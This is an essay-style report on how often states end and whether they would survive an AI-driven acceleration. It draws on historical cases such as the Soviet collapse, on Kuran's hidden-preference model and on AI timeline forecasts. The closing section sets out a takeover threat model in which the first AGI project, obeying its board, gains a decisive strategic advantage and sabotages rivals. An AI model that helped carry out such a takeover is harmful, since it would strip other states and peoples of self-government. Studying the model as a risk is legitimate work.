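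Fazal's own explanation is a norm, or shared standard of behavior, against conquest, backed by the United States. *Might Unmakes Right* (Hathaway and Shapiro 2025) traces the norm to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war as a tool of policy. One objection is that Italy, Japan, Germany and the Soviet Union conquered many countries in the next seventeen years. Defenders of the norm can answer that the victors of the Second World War undid most of these conquests, though the Soviet Union kept the Baltic states until 1991.

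Nuclear weapons gave the great powers a strong reason not to fight each other. They explain less well why conquerors mostly left alone the many states with no such weapons and no nuclear ally. Nuclear weapons can also protect a conqueror. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, but no country was prepared to fight nuclear-armed Russia directly for Ukraine.

One explanation for the decline of conquest is that rich modern economies depend less on land. *Holding the World Together?* (Schultz 2025) cites evidence that states make fewer territorial claims as they develop and rely less on natural resources. This explanation is stronger than the argument that trade made it cheaper to buy another country's oil or grain than to seize its fields, because Europe traded heavily before 1914 and its states went on conquering.

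American power mattered most where Washington chose to use it, as in Kuwait, but Washington tolerated Israel's seizures of territory in 1967 and Turkey's in 1974. Schultz adds that Latin American governments had settled most of their border disputes by the 1930s, and that African governments agreed to keep their colonial borders because redrawing any of them could unsettle the others. Neither region needed the United States to enforce these arrangements.

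These explanations overlap, and two centuries of history aren't enough to separate them cleanly, but they have different implications for the future. If American policy caused the decline, a new president could undo it. If the sources of wealth and military power caused it, Schultz expects it to last unless those sources change dramatically, as they would in a singularity.

The norm against conquest has also preserved some states that might otherwise have disappeared. The political scientist Boaz Atzili argues that rulers with secure borders had less need to build strong states. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, could take his country's wealth for himself partly because he didn't need an army able to defend its frontiers. The sociologist Ann Hironaka found that outsiders who could no longer annex a weak neighbour often prolonged its civil wars instead.

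### The norm in 2025 and 2026

In an interview with *E-International Relations* after Russia took Crimea in 2014, Fazal guessed that the West would have responded much more strongly if Russia had tried to take all of Ukraine. Russia tried in 2022, and the West did respond much more strongly. Ukraine has kept its government, its army and most of its territory, and most members of the United Nations have rejected Russia's annexations.

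Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Legitimate land grabs* (2025) reports that the response has weakened since, and that Fazal fears the norm could suffer a "death of a thousand cuts". In RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025), she described it as an already crumbling pillar. She worries most about other governments recognising a partial conquest. One American draft plan, described in TRT World's *Ukraine to cede Donbass region to Russia*, would have had the United States recognise Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk as de facto Russian.

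In October 2026, Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) reported a later American plan that offered Ukraine investment and European Union membership if it gave up joining NATO. On 11 November, Ukraine rejected an American proposal to redraw the borders of Donetsk and Luhansk, according to The Moscow Times' *Украина отвергла предложение Трампа о пересмотре границ Донбасса* (2026). Russia was demanding about 5,200 square kilometres that its army had failed to capture in nearly five years. Deschide.md's *Manevra prin care Trump vrea să-i împace pe Putin* (2026) reported that Russia controlled about 99% of Luhansk that month and that Ukraine still held over a fifth of Donetsk.

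The United States also spent months threatening to take Greenland from Denmark, its ally. In September 2026 the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement that lets American forces expand on the island, according to Boston 25 News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump*. The text, on the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* page, reaffirms Denmark's sovereignty and territorial integrity. Denmark's parliament approved it by 109 votes to none on 19 November, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Đan Mạch thông qua thỏa thuận an ninh với Mỹ và Greenland* (2026). The United States got much of what it wanted without moving a border, though it took threats that Washington would once have condemned from another country.

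Schultz thinks a general return to conquest is unlikely because most borders are no longer in dispute. By his estimate, 80% of neighbouring pairs of states in 2025 had never had a territorial dispute or had settled their last one at least twenty years earlier. Only 7%, or 24 pairs, had an active dispute that had involved military force in the previous twenty years. Goettlich suggests that the rule against conquest may change rather than disappear. In the nineteenth century it protected Europeans from each other but excluded almost everyone else, and a future version could also protect only some states.

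### Leaders and followers

The states that industrialised first mostly lasted. Of the eight great powers of 1900 (Britain, France, Germany, Russia, Austria-Hungary, Italy, Japan and the United States), seven still exist under much the same names, and only Austria-Hungary has gone for good. Over the past two centuries, all 120 of the mostly small states that Butcher and Griffiths added to their dataset in 2020 ended, and only a few came back.

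Even the leading industrial states suffered major losses. Germany occupied most of France, the Allies took over the government of Germany in 1945 and divided it, and American forces ran Japan until 1952. Almost all of this damage came from other industrial powers rather than poorer states, and some of the largest losses came from inside. Austria-Hungary broke up along national lines in 1918 as it lost a war, and the Russian state fell apart twice in the twentieth century, the second time while it had thousands of nuclear warheads and faced no invasion.

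## How can a powerful state come apart in a few years?

The Soviet Union fell apart in little more than three years, despite its nuclear arsenal. It had already survived two devastating wars and several famines, as the political scientist Mark Beissinger notes in *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State*. It had more than 270 million people in the mid-1980s, according to *The Belavezha Accords signed*, a page of Russia's Presidential Library.

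Hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to collapse. The dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in a 1969 essay whether it would survive until 1984, but he thought a war with China would destroy it. Beissinger (2009) writes in *Nationalism and the Collapse of Soviet Communism* that when Mikhail Gorbachev began to relax censorship in late 1986, a break-up seemed unimaginable to the vast majority of citizens and even to most dissidents.

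### November 1988 to December 1991

The Soviet Union consisted of fifteen republics. Each was formally sovereign, with its own parliament, ministries and borders, but the Communist Party in Moscow made the important decisions. On 16 November 1988 Estonia's parliament declared that its laws took precedence over Soviet ones. Lithuania declared full independence on 11 March 1990, and the Soviet government responded with an economic blockade. Latvia and Estonia followed that spring. Gorbachev called the Baltic declarations illegal, according to *Nationalities in the USSR*.

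Russia, which had about half the Soviet population, declared its sovereignty on 12 June 1990. By mid-December every republic had done so, and officials across the country could choose between Soviet laws and those of their republic. In January 1991, fourteen civilians died when Soviet troops seized the television tower in Vilnius, Lithuania's capital.

Gorbachev then tried to save the Union by giving its republics more power. In a referendum in March 1991, more than three-quarters of voters supported a renewed federation, though six republics refused to take part. The republics' leaders were due to sign a new treaty on 20 August. The day before, a group that included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, announced a state of emergency and confined Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's elected president, defied them from the top of a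 tank in Moscow. The plotters' troops never stormed the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within three days.

The failed coup of August 1991 destroyed the Soviet Union, which its leaders had meant to save. Yeltsin suspended the Communist Party in Russia on 23 August, and Ukraine declared independence the next day. In September a new State Council of Gorbachev and the republics' leaders approved independence for the Baltic republics. The historian Lewis Siegelbaum writes in *The End of the Soviet Union* that the council achieved nothing else. On 1 December about 90% of Ukrainian voters chose independence.

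A week later Yeltsin and the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus met at a hunting lodge in Belarus and signed an agreement declaring that the Soviet Union "has ceased to exist" (The Moscow Times, 2013). Eight more republics joined them on 21 December, and Gorbachev resigned on 25 December.

American policy does not explain the Soviet collapse. The National Security Archive (2021), which publishes declassified documents, found that President George H. W. Bush wanted to keep the Soviet Union together throughout 1991. One of his officials feared a "Yugoslavia with nuclear weapons". The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, favoured a break-up, but Bush told Gorbachev as late as October that he supported the central government.

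### Kuran's hidden preferences

The economist Timur Kuran had published a theory of such surprises a few months before the Berlin Wall fell. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, starts from the fact that people who dislike their government often hide it while the opposition looks weak. Each person weighs the rewards of being on the stronger side against the discomfort of lying about what they think. Let x be how much someone privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and S the share of people they expect to back it openly. Supporting the government is then worth

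f(1 − S) + N(1 − x),

and supporting the opposition is worth

F(S) + N(x).

Here f and F are the rewards each side can offer, which grow as that side grows, and N is the value of being honest. As S rises, the opposition's rewards go up and the government's go down, so people with milder grievances start to switch. Each person therefore has a threshold, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had already defined for riots as the proportion of a group that someone must see join before joining too.

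Suppose ten people work in a ministry, and each will criticise the government openly only after seeing a certain number of colleagues do it. Their thresholds are

0, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8.

The first person speaks out. The next two would each speak out only if they saw two critics, but they see only one, so they keep quiet, and so does everyone else. A visitor would conclude that nine out of ten staff are loyal.

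Now one of the people with a threshold of 2 is passed over for promotion. That person's threshold drops to 1, and they join the first critic, making two. The other person with a threshold of 2 joins next, then both people with a threshold of 3, and the number of critics rises from three to five, seven, nine and ten. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.1 to 4.0.

Average discontent is a poor predictor of revolt. If all ten had a threshold of 1, they would be much more willing to rebel, but nobody would speak out first. The timing of arrests also matters. If the police arrest the first critic on the first day, nobody else speaks out. If they wait to arrest that person until seven people have spoken out, the other six carry on and the last three still join.

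Kuran measures how explosive a situation is as the size of the possible shift in open opposition minus the push needed to start it. If it would jump from 0% to 100% once people believed that 20% supported the opposition, the score is 0.8. Until then, the government would look just as secure as one with a score of zero.

Kuran's historical evidence is mostly about how badly informed people were. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who replaced him, told close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) extends the argument to Eastern Europe in 1989 and predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise the world.

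The theory is hard to test, because nobody can observe thresholds in advance and they can explain almost any sudden revolt afterwards. But it weakens one argument for continuity, because we would expect decades of calm both in a state with real support and in one with much hidden opposition.

### How protest spread

Beissinger studied thousands of Soviet demonstrations from these years. Demonstrations with nationalist but not democratic demands were almost three times as common as those with democratic but not nationalist demands, and they drew ten times as many people. Demonstrations about economic issues were weaker still, although living standards were falling sharply.

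Protesters in different republics learned from each other, and some organised this exchange deliberately. By June 1988 Ukrainian, Armenian, Georgian and Baltic dissidents had set up a joint coordinating committee. Movements modelled on the Baltic "popular fronts" then appeared in most of the country, and Baltic activists helped them, partly because the Soviet government would find it harder to suppress many revolts than one. Beissinger has little doubt that the government would easily have crushed the Balts if they had been alone. He also thinks repression could have stopped the movements in 1988 or early 1989, which fits the ministry example.

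By 1991 the army was much less reliable. Soldiers had killed protesters in Tbilisi, Georgia's capital, in April 1989, and the outrage made later operations controversial. Beissinger reports that most officers in command of key units during the August coup had already been sent to put down nationalist unrest. They refused orders to use force against people of their own nationality.

Hidden preferences are probably only part of the explanation. Kuran defines a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot, and Ukrainians held two such ballots nine months apart. In March 1991 about 70% of voters supported a renewed union, and in December about 90% supported independence. The questions were different, and in March most Ukrainians also backed their republic's sovereignty, so the results aren't directly comparable. But such a large swing suggests that, as Beissinger argues,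 many people changed their minds when events elsewhere made independence look possible.

Other scholars put more weight on the failing economy, the cost of competing with the United States, and officials who saw a chance to get rich. These explanations don't easily account for the communist states that survived. China, Vietnam, North Korea, Laos and Cuba also had failing economies or faced foreign military pressure. Their rulers did not open up politics as Gorbachev did, and China's army obeyed when its leaders sent it against protesters in June 1989.

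### Why the country broke up as well

Revolutions do not usually end states. Iran kept its borders after the 1979 revolution, and most of its ministries carried on under new rulers. Poland, Hungary, Bulgaria, Romania, Albania and Mongolia all lost their communist regimes around 1990 but stayed intact. The three European communist states that were federations of national republics, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, all broke up.

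The Soviet republics had institutions that the opposition could take over. A movement that won an election in Lithuania gained a parliament, a police force and a territory with defined borders. Communist officials could also switch their allegiance to a republic. Leonid Kravchuk, a party propagandist who had fiercely opposed Ukraine's nationalists, adopted their cause during 1990 and won the presidency in December 1991. Beissinger adds that because the regime had founded the multinational state, a challenge to one was bound to become a challenge to the other.

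Federations do not always break up, however. Russia contained its own national republics, most of which had declared sovereignty by early 1991. All but Tatarstan and Chechnya signed a new federal treaty in March 1992. Tatarstan reached its own agreement in 1994, and Russia fought two wars to keep Chechnya.

### What carried over

| Part of the Soviet state | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Borders between the republics | They became international borders |
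| Officials | Former senior Communists led about ten of the fifteen new states at the end of 1991 |
| Foreign debt, roughly $70 billion | Russia took on nearly all of it in return for Soviet property abroad, and made the last payment in 2017 |
| Permanent seat on the UN Security Council | Russia took it over on 24 December 1991 without a vote |
| Nuclear weapons | Russia kept control, and the last warheads left the other republics in 1996 |

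Moving the weapons was the most dangerous part. The National Security Archive counts over 3,000 long-range warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, and fourteen of the fifteen republics had shorter-range ones. The three governments gave up their warheads partly in exchange for promises, signed in Budapest in 1994, that Russia, Britain and the United States would respect their borders. Russia broke its promise to Ukraine in 2014.

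Russia succeeded in claiming the Soviet Union's UN seat because the other republics and the great powers accepted the claim. When Serbia and Montenegro claimed Yugoslavia's seat in 1992, the UN refused, and they had to join as a new member in 2000.

Continuity was greatest in the republics with the weakest protests. In Central Asia, for example, Communist leaders mostly stayed in power under new party names. Beissinger describes all the new states as fragments of the old state's authority. Some of these fragments broke up further. Moldova still does not control the government of Transnistria, and Georgia still does not control those of Abkhazia and South Ossetia.

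### The Baltic states' claim

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania say they are the same states that were founded in 1918, not new ones created in 1991. The Soviet Union occupied them in June 1940, after a secret agreement with Nazi Germany, and annexed them that August. Their governments argue that the annexation was illegal, so the states continued to exist in law under occupation. The United States declared in July 1940 that it would not recognise the annexation, and Baltic diplomats kept their missions open in Washington for the next fifty-one years.

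The claim had practical results. In 1990 Lithuania declared that it was re-establishing the old state, and Latvia restored its 1922 constitution. The three countries refused to take on a share of Soviet debts. Estonia and Latvia gave automatic citizenship only to people who had been citizens in 1940 and their descendants, which left hundreds of thousands of Soviet-era settlers without it.

But legal continuity did not restore everything. Russia kept districts that had belonged to Estonia and Latvia before the war, and the UN admitted all three countries as new members. The ministries and courts that began work in 1991 were mostly those of the Soviet republics. By Fazal's test, control of foreign policy, the three states died in 1940 and came back half a century later. Russia still disputes that there was an occupation. The claim of continuity, like the French government's declaration in 1944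 that the Republic had never ceased to exist, is more informative about rights and debts than about who governed.

### Defeat and divorce

Austria-Hungary broke up even faster, but it was losing a war. The Habsburg family had ruled Austria since 1282, and in 1914 their empire had about 50 million people. On 16 October 1918, with the army failing and the cities hungry, Emperor Karl offered to turn the Austrian half into a federation. Czechoslovakia declared independence on 28 October, the southern Slavs did so the next day, and Hungary ended its union with Austria on the 31st. Austria-Hungary signed an armistice three days later.

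Defeat alone did not break up Austria-Hungary, because Germany lost the same war, along with its monarchy and some of its territory, but stayed one country. Austria-Hungary, like the Soviet Union, had rival governments ready to take over. Czech politicians had sat in the Austrian parliament for decades, and the Allies had recognised a Czechoslovak leadership in exile. Czechoslovakia's first law kept all existing laws in force for the time being, and the country's courts went on applying Austrian law in Bohemia and Hungarian law in Slovakia for many years.

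Czechoslovakia itself ended without a war or a mass uprising. The June 1992 elections brought Václav Klaus to power in the Czech republic and Vladimír Mečiar in Slovakia, and the two could not agree on how strong a common government should be. They negotiated a split, the federal parliament narrowly approved it in November, and the country ceased to exist at midnight on 31 December. Polls found that only about a third of people in either republic wanted the split, and the leaders held no referendum. The two governments divided movable property two to one, roughly in line with population, and each joined the UN as a new member.

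In that case, two sets of leaders who each had a government at home were enough, without a cascade of public opinion. This complicates Alexander's argument that the present order will last because powerful people want to keep it. Kravchuk wanted to stay in power, and by late 1991 the best way to do so was for Ukraine to leave the Soviet Union. The self-interest of officeholders preserved the parliaments, ministries and police of Ukraine and Uzbekistan while helping to end the Soviet Union. Nuclear weapons did not help hold the union together, since Gorbachev could not use them against his own republics.

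Similar pressure might produce a change of regime in a centralised state such as France, where officials have no ready-made governments to defect to. It would be more dangerous in a federation whose regional populations already think of themselves as nations. The kind of collapse Kuran and Beissinger describe depends on officials and soldiers changing sides, so it would be much less likely in either kind of state if obedient AI had replaced them.

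## Can past rates be applied to much faster change?

Every historical rate of state death is measured per calendar year, which works for forecasting a decade that resembles past ones. In a singularity, however, a century's worth of inventions, wars and reversals of fortune might happen within ten years. Forecasters would then need to raise the yearly rate if the risk of state death depends on how much happens rather than on how much time passes.

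### A century in a decade

The philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that once AI can do the work of human researchers, technology will more likely than not advance as much in ten years as it did in the last hundred, unless people agree to slow AI down.

Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because each year companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models and can run a model of a given ability about ten times more cheaply. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI does only a small share of the world's research, but it would largely determine how fast the total grows once AI effort matched human effort.

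Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because easy discoveries run out and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Given this, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that effort would have to grow 600-fold over a decade, or nearly double every year, to produce a century's progress in that time. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their conservative projection for the decade after AI matches humans is ten-million-fold growth, which leaves plenty of room for error. They expect much faster progress in mathematics and computing than in fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development.

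To show what this pace would mean, they compress the century after 1925 into ten years. In this timeline, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War takes seven months. Thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a single year, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

If everything sped up equally, including armies, elections and human thought, history would take the same course in less time. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think technology would speed up much more than people would. They compare this to a twentieth century with all the same inventions but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. It is hard to say whether states would end more or less often. Conquerors would still need time to take over and govern a country, but defenders would have much less time to respond to a new weapon.

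### Growth in the farming and industrial eras

Economic growth has sped up greatly before, so we can check whether state deaths sped up with it. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson divided the last two million years into eras of hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady growth rate. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimated that world output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and doubles about every 15 years now, which is 60 times as fast.

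Hanson fits the data in two ways. If the output of successive eras adds up, output doubled every 860 years under farming and doubles every 15 under industry. In the version he prefers, old and new ways of producing things can support each other, and the doubling times are 909 and 6.3 years. Actual growth is slower than a 6.3-year doubling time implies because the world is still partway through the shift to industry.

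These estimates rest on only 54 data points. The economist Brad DeLong estimated world output for most of history from population, since income per person changed little, so a doubling of output in the farming era mostly means a doubling of population. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* uses DeLong's figures to list the doublings since AD 0, which took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years. This looks more like continuous acceleration, with a slowdown after 1975, than a jump between two steady rates. In *does economic history point toward a singularity*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant who had modelled long-run growth called the data "so bad" that fancy mathematics might not beat verbal argument. On any of these readings, though, output now grows tens of times faster than it did in the ancient world.

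Hanson writes that if the next era sped up growth by as much as farming and industry did, the economy would double every week to every month. (Starting from a 15-year doubling time, his multiples of 60 to 250 give three weeks to three months. His range fits the 6.3-year figure better.) With a transition as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling yearly within three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

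### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a state's risk of ending is 0.5% a year. Fazal's count of state deaths between 1816 and 1945 gives about that rate. The website Resilience mentions a study of historical crises in which the average polity lasted 201 years, which implies about the same rate if the risk is constant.

If risk follows the calendar, the share of states that survive the next ten years is

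0.995^10 ≈ 0.95.

If risk follows technological change, and ten years hold a century of it, the share is

0.995^100 ≈ 0.61.

Of today's 195 or so states, about 185 would remain in the first case and about 118 in the second.

Risk might instead follow the growth of world output. One doubling in the farming era took 900 years. At a 0.5% annual risk of state death, that comes to 4.5 expected deaths, so a territory would have gone through four or five states in that time. The chance that a single state survives a doubling would be e^(−4.5), or about 1%.

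The twentieth century is a good test of this idea. According to HumanProgress, world output rose from $3.4 trillion in 1900 to more than $121 trillion in 2018, which is just over five doublings. Five doublings would mean 22.5 expected deaths for each state that existed in 1900, leaving it about a one in six billion chance of still existing. But seven of the eight great powers of 1900 still exist, as do Sweden, Switzerland, Thailand and most of Latin America. The idea fails even at the 0.3% a year that Kemp's average lifespan implies, which would make the chance about one in 700,000.

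Risk might still rise with growth, but less than proportionally. Suppose yearly risk is proportional to g^θ, where g is the growth rate. With θ = 0, yearly risk doesn't depend on growth, and with θ = 1, it rises in full proportion to growth. Between 1816 and 1945 output doubled roughly every fifty years, about 18 times as fast as in the farming era. The highest estimate of yearly risk for that period, 1.5% from Butcher and Griffiths's wider list, is five times Kemp's premodern figure. That gives 18^θ = 5, so θ is about 0.56. Another tenfold speed-up would then multiply the risk by about 3.6, to 5.4% a year, and about 58% of states would survive the decade.

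Even this is probably too pessimistic about the past, since the wider list, unlike Kemp's, includes many tiny states. The formula also fails after 1945. Output grew faster than ever before, doubling in the twenty years to 1960 and again in the next fifteen, while violent state death almost stopped.

The idea that risk follows technology is harder to test because no measure of technological progress goes back to the first states. But inventions surely came much more than five times as fast in 1900 as in Roman times, so the 61% figure would overstate the losses if the next speed-up affected states as the last one did.

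### What might drive the risk instead

Gaps between rivals explain nineteenth-century conquests better than growth does, since industry was most dangerous to states that didn't have it. With faster progress, the same delay would leave a state further behind. At the twentieth century's pace, an air force three years behind its rival has slightly worse aircraft. At ten times that pace, a three-year delay equals thirty years of progress, roughly the difference between the biplanes of 1914 and the jets of 1944. However, if two rivals stay level as they speed up, neither becomes easier to conquer.

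The gap matters more if a state can't adapt in time. At ten times the speed, Japan would have had thirteen months of warning instead of eleven years, and less than a year for its reforms. China's 53 years, which were not enough, would have shrunk to just over five.

States can also fail because they grow faster than their institutions. *Unbalanced social–ecological acceleration led to state formation failure in early medieval Poland* describes how farming, trade and political power intensified in tenth-century Poland as a new state formed. Its rulers needed to build political, economic and cultural networks at the same time and failed, and the state collapsed. This is a single case, chosen because it went wrong, and a Polish state re-emerged within decades.

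By one test in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, continuity prevails if labour markets, schools and law adjust within years, and a break with the past becomes more likely if change overwhelms them within months. AI advisers could help governments adjust, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human thinking and institutional timetables to hold governments back.

Protection by other states probably best explains the low death rate of states since 1945, whether it came from American power, alliances or the norm against conquest. But protectors also need time to act. Freeing Kuwait took seven months, and if technology were advancing ten times as fast, a conqueror could gain almost six years' worth of new weapons in that time.

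Historians can't yet weigh these explanations against each other over the long run. When Kemp described his dataset of premodern states, he still hoped to add details about why each one ended.

### Survivors, shared shocks and reference classes

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. Even a good base rate would be hard to use here, for three reasons.

Long-lasting states are overrepresented in the data. *Cliopatria*, a database of polities from 3400 BC to 2024, includes an analysis of nearly 700 polities, limited to those that lasted at least fifty years and reached 100,000 square kilometres. If states ended at a constant rate of 0.5% a year, 22% would end before age fifty and be left out. The rest would last 250 years on average, compared with 200 for all states, so a researcher who divided one by 250 would estimate the annual risk at 0.4%.

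Survivor bias also affects how people describe past upheavals. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* lists seven, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that institutions eventually absorbed them all. The list includes the Columbian Exchange, the movement of crops, animals, people and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. The Spanish and English states absorbed it, but the Aztec and Inca states did not survive it.

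A singularity could also hit every state at once. If each of 195 states independently has a 5% chance of ending in a decade, about ten will end, and there is practically no chance that a hundred will. If there is instead a 5% chance of one event that ends them all, the expected number is the same, but most likely none will end. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the average rate which case applies.

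No event has ended states worldwide in the roughly fifty centuries that states have existed, and this is the best evidence about the risk of one. The record is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with any risk from zero to about 6% per century. Some shocks, such as the Mongol conquests, have ended many neighbouring states together, so state deaths have never been fully independent.

The answer depends most on the choice of comparable cases, or reference class. The table below applies different rates of state death to ten ordinary years and to ten years with a century's worth of change.

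| Reference class | Rough yearly risk | Survive ten ordinary years | Survive a century in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premodern states, from Kemp's average | 0.3% | 97% | 74% |
| Fazal's states, 1816–1945 | 0.5% | 95% | 61% |
| The wider list, 1816–1945 | 1.5% | 86% | 22% |
| Great powers of 1900, counting only Austria-Hungary as ended | 0.1% | 99% | 90% |
| The same, also counting France in 1940, Germany and Japan in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1991 | 0.8% | 92% | 45% |
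| All states since 1945 | 0.1% | 99% | 90% |

The last row is a rough count of about ten state deaths, including those of South Vietnam, East Germany, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia. It leaves out states restored after an occupation.

The post-1945 rate is the most recent, but it comes from a period in which conquest was unusually rare, and it would be the wrong rate if a singularity removed whatever made conquest rare. Rates from premodern states avoid that problem, but those states had no railways, telephones or nuclear weapons. According to a Washington State University release, modern societies differ from them in many ways, but Scheffer thinks the mechanisms that destabilised them are still relevant. Great powers may be a good comparison for the United States and China, and small kingdoms outside Europe a better one for countries with no AI industry.

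Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about history, including which period to extrapolate from and what shape the trend has. They cite the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier.

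### Does lasting long mean lasting longer?

Some people would skip the death rates and point out that the state has already lasted five thousand years. The general idea that old things will probably go on for a long time is often called the Lindy effect, after a New York delicatessen where comedians swapped theories about how long careers would last. In a simple version, the chance that something t years old lasts another s years is

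t / (t + s).

A 200-year-old state would have a 95% chance of surviving another ten years, and the state form would have a 99.8% chance.

This only works if the risk falls with age. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* describes species that lose most of their young, while the few that reach adulthood are fairly safe. Individual states don't seem to follow that pattern, since their risk never falls in Scheffer and colleagues' data.

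Age can also become a weakness when conditions change. *The mortality of companies* describes the theory that as firms adapt more closely to their market, they become more vulnerable to new kinds of shock. China's examination system is a plausible political example because it slowed the country's response to industrialization. Regimes, as opposed to states, sometimes follow a similar path. *Cliophysics* found that in many African countries the risk of regime change starts high, falls, and later rises again.

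The formula also assumes that we are looking at an ordinary moment in the thing's life. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived it from that assumption in 1993. Guests at a wedding shouldn't use it to predict how long the marriage will last, because they came to see the beginning. People who ask about the future of states because they expect a singularity may likewise be looking at an unusual moment.

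The result also depends on how we measure age. By Hanson's estimates, world output has doubled about fifteen times since the first states. A million-fold expansion would add another twenty doublings, and the formula would give the state form a 15/35 chance, or 43%, of lasting through it. That estimate is no more reliable than the 99.8% figure. The state form has a much better record than any particular state. The strongest reason to expect it to last is that new states have nearly always replaced old ones, which reflects how people respond to collapse rather than the age of the state form.

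### Forecasts of AI's speed in late 2026

All these calculations assume the speed-up will happen. In November 2026, forecasters moved its likely date much earlier, largely because of a report by the research group METR. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying that competitors could use it.

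Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which estimates from METR's report that AI is speeding up progress 1.7 times. The forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. They define such a researcher as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best ones without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

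Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives the summer of 2027, and extending what staff say about how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's own model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several depend on METR's findings and most come from recent trends at the same company.

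The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved a lot. In the spring, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward director Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even he put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo sees a chance of more than 50% (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two mainly disagree about whether AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips and data could improve AI many times over before progress stalled. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify high confidence.

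Others hold views in between. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat below 50%. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted the debate, expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the case against an imminent explosion, including the technologist Ramez Naam's argument that AI still automates only short pieces of research and that each gain produces a smaller speed-up than the last.

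Most of these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, not how quickly factories, armies or governments will change. One exception comes from Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who said that month that there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Mother Jones calls the idea of an overthrow that soon an outlier view, even among people who worry about AI takeover.

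Disagreement about the speed of change affects estimates of state survival less than the choice of past cases does. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the next ten years will hold a century of change, and otherwise expects an ordinary decade. At a risk of 0.5% a year, 88% of states would survive on average. Raising that chance to 80% lowers survival to 68%, a difference of 20 percentage points. By comparison, if a century of change does happen in ten years, survival is 22% based on the wider list of nineteenth-century states and 90% based on the great powers of 1900.

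## Why do some expect AI to end states quickly?

People who expect AI to end states within a few years usually predict one of two mechanisms. In the first, whoever builds the most advanced AI becomes powerful enough to take over every other state. In the second, cheap AI spreads so widely that private organisations do the work of government and states fall apart. Both predictions are based on claims about what AI would let people do, rather than on past rates of state death.

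### The first project to build AGI

The first mechanism goes back to Bostrom, who thought a singleton could form if one agency gained a decisive lead through an AI breakthrough and used it to stop others from catching up. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short work-in-progress note from the research group Forethought, describes how this might happen without anyone planning it.

Suppose a project builds AGI and knows how to make it follow instructions. Someone has to decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would also have final authority over any change to the rules. The board would then control the AGI and every system the AGI goes on to build.

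If a large enough intelligence explosion follows, those systems soon become superintelligent. The project then has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and power large enough to dominate the world. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed, and block rival AI projects by sabotage, persuasion or force. At that point the board governs the world, whether or not it meant to. It could hand power back, for example by publishing its models, but only if it chose to.

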